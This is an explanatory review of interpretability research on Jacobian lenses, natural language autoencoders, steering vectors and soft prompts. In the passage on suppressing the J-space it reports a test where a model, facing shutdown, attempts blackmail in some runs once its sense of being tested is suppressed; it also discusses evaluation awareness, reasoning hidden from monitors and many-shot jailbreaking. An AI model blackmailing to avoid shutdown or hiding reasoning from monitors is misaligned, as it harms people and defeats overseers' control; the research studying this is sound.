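Researchers turned to autoencoders because so many neurons seemed unreadable. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write that a single neuron often responds to several distinct concepts, which methods that describe a neuron in one pass struggle to capture. Superposition would explain these mixed responses, since a model can use one neuron for two concepts that rarely occur together and rely on other neurons to tell them apart.

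In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues study circuits, the sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. They find that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the directions from autoencoders, and use this to trace circuits from neurons alone. If this holds widely, researchers may not need to train an autoencoder to find which parts of a model caused an answer.

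The two findings are compatible because a behaviour can depend on a small number of neurons even if each of them also responds to unrelated things in other texts. This ambiguity may do little harm within one prompt, where the context rules out most of a neuron's other meanings. It is a bigger problem when scanning thousands of conversations for one concept, since an active neuron may mean something different in each. Neurons also show only what the feed-forward layers compute, so they give no direct way to read the output of the attention heads, which is also part of the residual stream.

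### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Words have an advantage as units because nobody has to work out what they mean. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the result is the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

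In the toy model from the first section, the reading at "bank" has no favourite before the attention layer and favours "water" after it.

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. This is plausible near the end of the model, where few updates remain, but it often fails in earlier layers because a later layer can read information from one direction and write it to another. Suppose a middle layer stores "water" in the second entry of the activation, and later layers move it to the first. At the middle layer, the activation (0, 2) then represents "water". If the unembedding columns are (1, 0) for "water" and (0, 1) for "money", the logit lens gives "water" a score of 0 and "money" a score of 2, so its top prediction is "money".

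*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do to a small change. Let *h*(t) be the activation at position *t* in some layer. Adding a tiny vector to it changes the final vectors at the same position and at later positions, because attention carries information forward. For tiny changes, the change in a final vector is the added vector multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry of the Jacobian gives the change in one entry of the final vector per unit of change in one entry of *h*(t).

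A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the words that the activation generally inclines the model to say, and the use that this particular text makes of it. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Say the Jacobian has the rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.4) in one prompt, and (−0.5, 1) and (1, −0.4) in another. The effects that differ between the prompts cancel, and the average has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (0, 2) by this matrix gives (2, 0), which the unembedding correctly turns into "water". With *U* for the unembedding matrix, the whole Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is:

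lens(h) = softmax(Uᵀ norm(J h))

The result is a ranking of all tokens in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves every vector unchanged. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its unembedding column *u* with *J h*, which equals the dot product of *Jᵀu* with *h*. Every token therefore has a direction *Jᵀu* at each layer, which researchers can use to intervene on activations as well as to read them. In the example, the direction for "water" at the middle layer is (0, 1).

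An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, suggests a likely reason: a trained predictor learns everything that usually follows from a representation of, say, basketball, including what later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it more closely reflects what the activation currently contains.

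### Unspoken steps in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations at every position, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

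Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the exchange produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the answers themselves started to work about 17% of the model's layers later, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs. If the "spider" exchange worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have started to work at the same depth.

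They also checked whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. Using average activations, they built a probe for each hidden step without the lens. They then split each probe into a sum of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The sum held only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. These are the results for 90 questions:

| What the researchers exchanged | Matching answer ranked first (%) |
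|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60 |
| The part of the probe made of lens directions | 61 |
| The remainder of the probe | 28 |
| The remainder, with the lens directions held at their normal values | 6 |

Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little effect on the answer, and the rest affected it mainly through the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few lens directions the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so variance is a poor guide to importance here. This matters for any method that researchers judge by how well it reconstructs activations.

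The weights give further evidence that later layers respond more strongly to lens directions than to the output vectors of single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues fed vectors of equal length into feed-forward layers and measured the size of the output. In the middle of the model, lens directions produced about ten times as much output as random directions, while the output vectors of single neurons produced about as much as random ones. Neurons may therefore be good units for describing how a layer computes something but not for describing what the next layer reads.

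### Suppressing the J-space

In the broadest test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning rather than just stop it from saying the answer. On questions with a hidden step, accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the range of layers was wide.

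The model could still classify the sentiment of a review, find an answer in a given passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. But it became much worse at summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering open factual questions, falling below an unmodified Haiku 4.5. On mathematical word problems, its performance dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

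Swapping single words showed the same division. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, it named the language as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in every case. A word's presence in the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task, just as a feature for "green" can be active in an answer that doesn't depend on it.

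Sometimes a word appears in the lens only when the task requires it. A model that breaks its lines at a regular width has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the lens as it did this. When someone asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

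This selectivity limits what a safety monitor could do with the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become as automatic as breaking lines and leave no trace there. Still, they found a good deal with the lens in tests of Claude's behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional".

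Normally, the model's written reasoning called the situation a test in 71% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the directions for a list of words about tests and fiction, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda is cautious about this experiment because suppressing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and the absence of "this is a test" from its reasoning may itself change how it behaves. The question about spiders avoids this problem because the model answers it with a single token, which is not the hidden word.

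### Where the lens works

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives sensible words from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones turn into predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian is too crude that far from the output.

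One test that doesn't rely on the lens also suggests a real change at the same depth. The researchers replaced a country's token embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other.

The lens also has one direction per token, so it can only show concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection" (an attempt to smuggle instructions into a model's input) appears as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. Exchanging number words often failed, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers with the directions for those tokens. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related, and at some positions the top words make no sense.

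How much of this carries over to other models is uncertain. Anthropic, which developed the lens, invited several outside commentaries. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of them and tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They confirmed the results on hidden English words in multilingual tasks, and had moderate success when they told the model to hold a concept in mind. Their poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Questions with a hidden step looked promising at first, but swapping the answers worked better than swapping the hidden steps, so those results do not show the two-stage process found in Claude. Nanda suggests that their own errors or the weaker model could explain the failures.

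They also saw the layers divide into four or five overlapping bands rather than three clean ones. AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports a stronger objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who ran Anthropic's own code on open-weight models and found no clear three-part structure. Hoel also notes that the logit lens already captures much of what the J-lens finds, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Nanda still finds good support for the main claim that models keep intermediate results in some shared working memory. On this view, the J-lens is one rough way of reading that memory, and its directions have no special status.

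Much of the public debate was about Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a system that makes selected information available to the whole brain. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. But they note that the J-space seems to hold more at once than human working memory and lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity. Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, argues that the J-space can't serve as a falsifiable measure of consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and none of the results on hidden steps depend on the comparison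 to the global workspace.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

Activation oracles, announced by the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They can express an inference such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English", which a ranked list of words conveys poorly. Training them requires questions with known answers, for example about a system prompt that the researchers wrote themselves. Known answers are much harder to get for questions about what a model infers but doesn't say.

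Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by using the activation itself as the standard. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token embedding in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. With *z* now standing for the description, the loss is the squared distance between the two vectors:

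loss = |h − reconstructor(z)|²

The structure is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, except that a few paragraphs of text replace the list of feature strengths. The reconstructor can be trained in the ordinary way. The verbalizer produces text by sampling, so it is trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% by the end of training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also become more informative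 over this period.

One test used a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had begun the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The change succeeded only about half the time, but it made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, so the description reflected something that influenced the rhyme.

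### Audits and invented details

The best evidence for the method is that it helped researchers trace a fault to its source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly indicated that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

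Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to automated agents and asked them to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The agents identified the root cause more often with this tool than with the other methods compared. They sometimes did so without access to the data that had caused the misbehaviour, which earlier tools had required.

The descriptions also contain false claims. The one for the rabbit couplet included a quoted line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer that does not appear in the prompt. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a particular king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. They look for claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more likely to be true.

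That helps with claims about the prompt, which anyone can check. Auditors most want to read claims about things the model never wrote, and these can't be checked directly. The team used indirect tests for whether a model suspects it is being evaluated. Descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often for actual evaluations than for ordinary conversations, and less often once the researchers had made an evaluation more realistic. This is decent evidence about averages over many conversations, but someone reading a single alarming description still won't know how much to trust it.

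A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a verbalizer's description is accurate or captures what matters. A verbalizer is a fluent language model with some training in summarising, so it can guess plausible details that fit a theme, and false details may not worsen the reconstruction. The unexplained variance could also be the part that matters, since the J-space accounts for very little of the variance but has a large effect on reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a given statement back to the part of the activation that led to it. With a sparse autoencoder or the J-lens, a reader can at least go back to a specific direction and change it.

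For now, cross-checking is the main safeguard. Nanda regards both the J-lens and natural language autoencoders as sources of hypotheses that a researcher must confirm in some other way. He adds that agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both may depend on how the model's activations relate to its vocabulary. In Anthropic's tests with an automated auditor, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders in some settings. It did much worse at explaining the switches of language.

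### When to look inside the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading that text is much easier than using any of these methods. Nanda expects the text to become less informative. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. On the hardest tasks, it has to write down intermediate results to get more steps. A more capable model can do more in a single pass through its layers, and could leave the most worrying steps out of the text. The results on word problems fit this account, since the model depended less on its J-space when it could write out its reasoning.

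Some future models may reason in vectors for long stretches without writing any steps, which would leave activations as the only record of their reasoning. But Nanda points out that methods that translate activations into words might work less well on such models, because training could move the vectors away from anything that corresponds to language.

The opposing argument is that text-based methods need fewer resources and are usually good enough. Marks, who is more optimistic about interpretability than many, concedes that an ordinary search through the training data was a strong competitor in one of Anthropic's auditing exercises. A member of the DeepMind team wrote in the same discussion that methods without access to a model's internals often explain its behaviour well enough today, but still considers interpretability worthwhile because those methods may not remain sufficient.

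DeepMind's team accordingly cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders in 2025, and that December it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer models. It now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only after these have failed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, where adding a simple vector to the activations worked better than more complex techniques.

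Two of the simple methods on that list, steering and probing, work on activations, so the team has turned away from elaborate decompositions more than from activations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this way of measuring progress favours whatever beats the simple methods today, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Anthropic has continued to work on decompositions. In the June 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson present a new variant of the sparse autoencoder.

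Heavy compute use is a weaker objection to the J-lens than to the other methods. The J-lens doesn't require training a second network, and Nanda reports that ten prompts give almost as good a lens as a thousand. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, computing a lens from four prompts took about an hour on eight GPUs. Reading an activation with the finished lens takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer, plus the model's existing unembedding.

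## How a prompt acts on internal vectors

Anyone who writes a prompt changes the activations that researchers read with probes, lenses and autoencoders, but without seeing them.

### The route from prompt to answer

When a developer puts "Answer in French." before a user's question, the instruction enters the model as token embeddings, just as the question does, and the weights don't change. The model computes the first token of the answer from the vector at the last position. The instruction sits at earlier positions, so it can affect the answer only through attention.

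Later positions therefore receive information from the instruction only through its keys and values. If you deleted the instruction's text but kept its keys and values in every layer, the model would give the same answer. Software that serves language models routinely does this when it stores the keys and values of a long system prompt and reuses them for many users.

An instruction can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations. It also pushes the question to later positions, which matters in some models, but this too affects the answer through the activations.

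### One attention head, before and after an instruction

The toy model from the first section has vectors with two entries and can output "bank", "water" or "money". The text is again "water bank", but this time we compute the attention. At "bank", one head gives "water" a score of 1 and "bank" itself a score of 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. After multiplication by the head's output matrix, the value vectors are (1, −1) for "water" and (0, 0) for "bank". The head therefore adds 0.73 × (1, −1) = (0.73, −0.73) to the residual stream at "bank", which started at (1, 1).

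Now put an instruction token, "finance", in front of the text. Its score is 2 and its value is (−1, 1).

| | "water bank" | "finance water bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "finance" | none | 0.67 |
| Weight on "water" | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Weight on "bank" | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Output of the head | (0.73, −0.73) | (−0.42, 0.42) |
| Residual stream at "bank" | (1.73, 0.27) | (0.58, 1.42) |
| Probability of "bank" | 0.28 | 0.31 |
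| Probability of "water" | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Probability of "money" | 0.14 | 0.48 |

One added token has changed the most probable continuation from "water" to "money", with the same weights throughout. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, give the general formula. If *w* is the attention weight on the added token and *v* is its value, then:

new output = w × v + (1 − w) × old output

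Here that is 0.67 × (−1, 1) + 0.33 × (0.73, −0.73), which gives (−0.42, 0.42) again. The added token moves the old output towards its own value but doesn't change how the head divides the rest of its attention. The weight on "water" is 2.7 times the weight on "bank" in both columns.

The formula is exact only when the vectors for "water" and "bank" enter the layer unchanged, as they do in the first layer. By the second layer, "finance" has already affected both vectors, so their queries, keys and values are different, and the ratio between their weights can change too.

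### Is this more than a truism?

One could object that it is true but trivial to say a prompt works through activations, because typing errors and strings of random letters do too. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so finding that a prompt changes a model's activations is not a discovery.

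A transformer's architecture guarantees that a prompt's effect passes through vectors, but only experiments can show what kind of effect it is. An instruction might change the activation for every text in a different way, with no common pattern, or it might make nearly the same change each time, in which case a short description would cover most of what it does.

### Shifts, rotations and affine maps

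In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave a model the same material under two different prompts. For one set of 1,920 short stories, for example, the prompts were "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They looked for a single map that would turn the activations under the first prompt into those under the second for every story.

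They used six open-weight models. OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B read text, and BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL also take images. The three text collections varied in emotion, writing style and number, and the three image collections varied in emotion, artistic style and the people shown. In every layer, the researchers took the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer. They tried five kinds of map, each of which includes the one before it as a special case:

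- Shift: add the same vector to every activation.
- Rotation with uniform scaling: also turn or mirror the whole cloud of activations, and enlarge or shrink it by one factor.
- Scaling by axis: after the rotation, stretch each axis by its own factor.
- Affine map: multiply by any matrix and add a vector, so that each new entry can mix all the old ones.
- Nonlinear map: use a small neural network with one hidden layer.

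They fitted each map on four fifths of the material and tested it on the rest. The score is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the map removes, with *A* and *B* for the two sets of activations and *f* for the map:

share explained = 1 − |B − f(A)|² / |B − A|²

Activations under the two prompts differed little in early layers, and the difference grew almost steadily with depth. A plain shift explained the largest share of this difference, especially in the early layers. The affine step added the next largest share, followed by rotation, while scaling by axis and the nonlinear network added least. The ranking was the same for all six types of prompt pair, including pairs in which prompt A was an irrelevant question such as "What is the capital of France?" However, shifts explained less of the difference in the early layers of OPT-2.7B, the oldest of the text models, than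 in those of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

This partly answers the objection. Nothing in the architecture requires a single vector, the same for every story, to account for so much of an instruction's effect.

A shift can't do everything, though, because it leaves the distances between activations as they were. Take four stories whose activations under the topic question are as follows:

joyful, about work = (3, 1)

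sad, about work = (3, −1)

joyful, about family = (−3, 1)

sad, about family = (−3, −1)

Stories with the same topic but different emotions are 2 apart, and stories with the same emotion but different topics are 6 apart, so the stories cluster by topic. Adding the same vector to all four or rotating them changes neither distance, and uniform scaling multiplies both by the same factor. To make the stories cluster by emotion, a map has to scale different directions by different amounts. For example, dividing the first entry by 3 and multiplying the second by 3 swaps the two distances.

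Under prompt B, real activations clustered by the property the prompt asked about, most clearly in the upper layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested which maps could reproduce this arrangement from the activations under prompt A. Scaling by axis helped somewhat, but the affine map was the first to come close. The nonlinear network did best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on scaling by axis.

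The affine map's only real competitor in the five-step list was scaling by axis, because shifts and rotations with uniform scaling could not have improved the clustering, whatever the data. Scaling by axis can stretch only along the axes that the rotation happened to select. The affine map is also very flexible. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so the map's matrix has almost 17 million free parameters, fitted to fewer than 2,000 texts. Testing on held-out texts guards against the worst overfitting. The fitted maps also stayed largely the same when the researchers reworded prompt B, but they carried over only partly to other collections of texts.

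### Replacing one activation

To test whether these maps capture what the model uses, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model under prompt A and replaced the last input token's activation in one layer with its mapped version. The model then generated up to 50 tokens, which they checked for keywords. For a joyful story about work, they checked whether the text mentioned any emotion, and then whether it mentioned the correct one.

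The shift alone was often enough to make the model answer the question in prompt B, although it had read only prompt A. Each more flexible map brought the answers closer to those produced by copying in the real activation from prompt B. Going from the shift to the rotation improved the answers most. Rotation can't change the clustering, so something besides better clustering also improves the answers. Presumably, the activations have to point in the directions that the fixed weights of later layers respond to.

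Even the real activation from prompt B can't fully recreate the effect of prompt B, because the keys and values at all earlier positions still come from prompt A. The experiment also covers only short instructions without examples and changes only one layer and one position at a time.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Prompts can also contain worked examples, such as "apple → red, lime → green, corn →". A model that continues with "yellow" has picked up the task without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson took the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer and inserted it into a run without the examples. The model still performed the task on a new word. They called this activation a task vector.

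Todd and colleagues found something similar using a different method. They averaged the outputs of a small set of attention heads over many prompts for one task, then added up the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to an activation made the model perform the task, even in text that looked nothing like the original examples.

These results suggested that the model compresses examples into one vector at the last position and then applies it. But Davidson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the model uses different components for examples than for written instructions, even when the task is the same, so a task may not have a single vector.

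### Representations spread over many tokens

A context can also change what the vectors for ordinary words represent. In *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Core Francisco Park and colleagues arranged familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave a model long sequences generated by stepping randomly between neighbouring words. At first, the activations for the words reflected their usual meanings. Once the sequence was long enough, the arrangement of the activations matched the grid. A single task vector doesn't describe this change, because it affects the activations for all the words.

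A note in the September 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates* reports a slower build-up in ordinary text. Jermyn and Gurnee compared English paragraphs with their French translations and measured what share of the features active in either version were active in both. This overlap was greater in the last sentences of matched paragraphs than in the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend, which suggests that features unrelated to meaning did not cause the increase. They take this as preliminary evidence that a model develops a fuller representation of a text as the text goes on.

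In *Just-in-Time and Distributed Task Representations in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li, Campbell, Chan and Lampinen studied where task representations form. Vectors that could restore a task in another run appeared only at certain tokens, although a probe could identify the task throughout the context. For longer tasks with several parts, the models relied on information spread across more tokens.

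*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the last positions can lack important information. The researchers gave models records of coin tosses and copied the activations at the end of a 64-toss record into the end of an 8-toss record. The prediction moved at most 14% of the way to that of the longer record, and new tosses could change it as easily as before. They propose that the models estimate the evidence again from the earlier tokens each time instead of keeping a running count. If so, the effect of a prompt lies mostly in the keys and values that attention can read, and the last activation holds only what the model has just retrieved from them.

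### Examples and added vectors as changes in log-odds

If prompts work by changing activations, the effects of a prompt and of a directly added vector should combine in some regular way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equation for this. The equation predicts what the paper calls a "belief", the probability that the model's answers fit a given concept, such as a narcissistic character.

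The equation starts from Bayes' rule, by which the odds after seeing evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which examples contribute one term. In practice each further example counts for less, so in this term the equation raises the number of examples, *N*, to a power below 1.

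A steering vector contributes the other term. Suppose, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests, that a linear probe can read the log-odds of the concept from an activation. Adding *m* times a direction to the activation then changes the probe's reading by a constant times *m*, whatever the text. Together:

log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

In this equation, *b* is the starting value without examples or steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of the steering vector, γ is the strength of the examples, and α is how quickly their returns diminish. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

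For example, let *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the term for the examples is the square root of *N*. Steering then adds 2 to the log-odds:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The probability hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off, which makes an S-shaped curve. Steering moves the curve to the left and leaves its shape alone. The concept becomes more likely than its opposite where the log-odds pass zero, at this number of examples:

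N* = (−(a × m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1−α))

In the table, the threshold is 36 examples without steering and 16 with it. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them, depends on reaching such a threshold. The equation implies that modest steering of the activations can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples per prompt. Each example paired a question about whether the model would say a given statement with the answer that a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other characters would give. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the model's average answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. The correlations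 alone are not very surprising, because smooth S-shaped curves are easy to fit with four constants. The stronger result is that a single set of constants described the effects of both the examples and the steering, without an extra term for their interaction.

Very strong steering pushed activations beyond the range where the equation applies. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The equation was also fitted to averages over many questions, so it gives little information about any one answer.

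### The same answer with different staying power

Li and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that equal predictions can differ in how much evidence it would take to change them. For example, two heads in four tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next few tosses should change the first estimate far more than the second.

The researchers used a steering vector to make a model that had read one record of tosses predict as if it had read a different one. When they added the vector only once, at the last positions of the record, sixteen new tosses removed most of its effect in two models. At most 12% of the effect remained in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, while real records kept 42% and 43% of theirs. A neutral passage about a library left the effect in place, so the new tosses, not the added distance, had removed it. When the researchers kept adding the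 vector at every position, it acted as a constant change in the log-odds that new tosses did not remove, as Bigelow's equation predicts. The equation thus describes steering that continues throughout the text. A single intervention behaves differently, and its effect varies by model. In Qwen3.8-27B, an effect added once lasted about as well as that of a real record.

The form of the evidence also affected how much weight it kept when new evidence arrived. An ideal observer treats 64 written-out tosses and a summary of their totals as the same evidence. In nine open-weight models, the written-out tosses kept as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses should, and the summary kept as much as 9 to 151 should. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When models first wrote down the totals in their reasoning, both forms kept as much weight as 58 to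 67 tosses should. A developer who replaces a long conversation with a short summary may therefore get the same next answer from the model but different reactions to what the user says afterward.

### Soft prompts

A written prompt can supply only vectors that are rows of the embedding table. A soft prompt removes this restriction. A developer puts a few vectors in front of the token embeddings, runs the model on examples with known answers, and adjusts the vectors to make those answers more probable, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The trained vectors usually match no row of the table, so they don't correspond to any words. A related method, prefix-tuning, trains vectors at these positions in every layer.

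Petrov and colleagues point out that every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made of its token embeddings, but some soft prompts have no written equivalent. They ran LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens as the entire prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By adjusting a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively. They also constructed a transformer in which one soft vector can produce any completion, because its entries encode the tokens to write. This proves that such a model can be built, but it is little evidence about how trained models behave.

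In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict tosses of coins with random biases. They then looked for a written prompt of six tokens that would prepare the models for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Each token is heads or tails, so there are only 64 such prompts, few enough to try them all.

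An ideal predictor trained on random coins gives heads a probability of (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). After a prompt with one head in six tosses, this is 2/8 = 0.25. If the next toss is heads, it rises to 3/9 = 0.33, although the coin hasn't changed, because six tosses are too few to determine the coin's bias. None of the 64 possible six-toss prompts gave optimal predictions, but a soft prompt of six vectors did, in both a transformer and an older kind of network. It put the model into an internal state that no six tosses could produce. Soft prompts even made an untrained transformer predict random coins almost optimally, at least for sequences no longer than those used to tune the prompt.

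The advantage of soft prompts also appears in real language models. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose arbitrary probability distributions for the next token and searched for prompts that would make a model produce them. Soft prompts generally came closer than written ones. Neither kind matched medium-entropy targets well, where the probability is neither concentrated on a few tokens nor spread almost evenly. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training doesn't seem to be the cause.

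Editing activations directly can also produce activations that no text can. Only finitely many texts fit in a model's context, while activations can vary continuously. Mishra and colleagues prove that an activation changed by an ordinary steering vector almost surely matches that of no written prompt. A vector designed to create a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next. The proof covers only exact matches, so some text might still come close enough to produce the same behaviour. Their searches in three open-weight models found no such text, but nobody can search all possible prompts.

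### What prompts cannot do

Soft prompts also have limits. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Retraining all the weights worked, but prefix-tuning did not. The new task required the attention head to attend to the largest numbers first, but a prefix only reduces attention to all the numbers by the same proportion, just as "finance" reduced attention to "water" and "bank". Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts of every kind can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach it tasks that need new attention patterns.

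Genewein and colleagues found another limit when each sequence came from one of two coins, with heads 20% or 80% of the time. The best predictor starts with equal probability on those two biases and none on the values in between. No record of tosses can put a model trained on all possible coins into that state, because any record makes a single bias most likely. This argument doesn't apply to soft prompts, but they also fell short, even with 25 vectors. Changing the weights solved the problem. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related result, that no soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer learn certain datasets, including one with just two examples that share a token.

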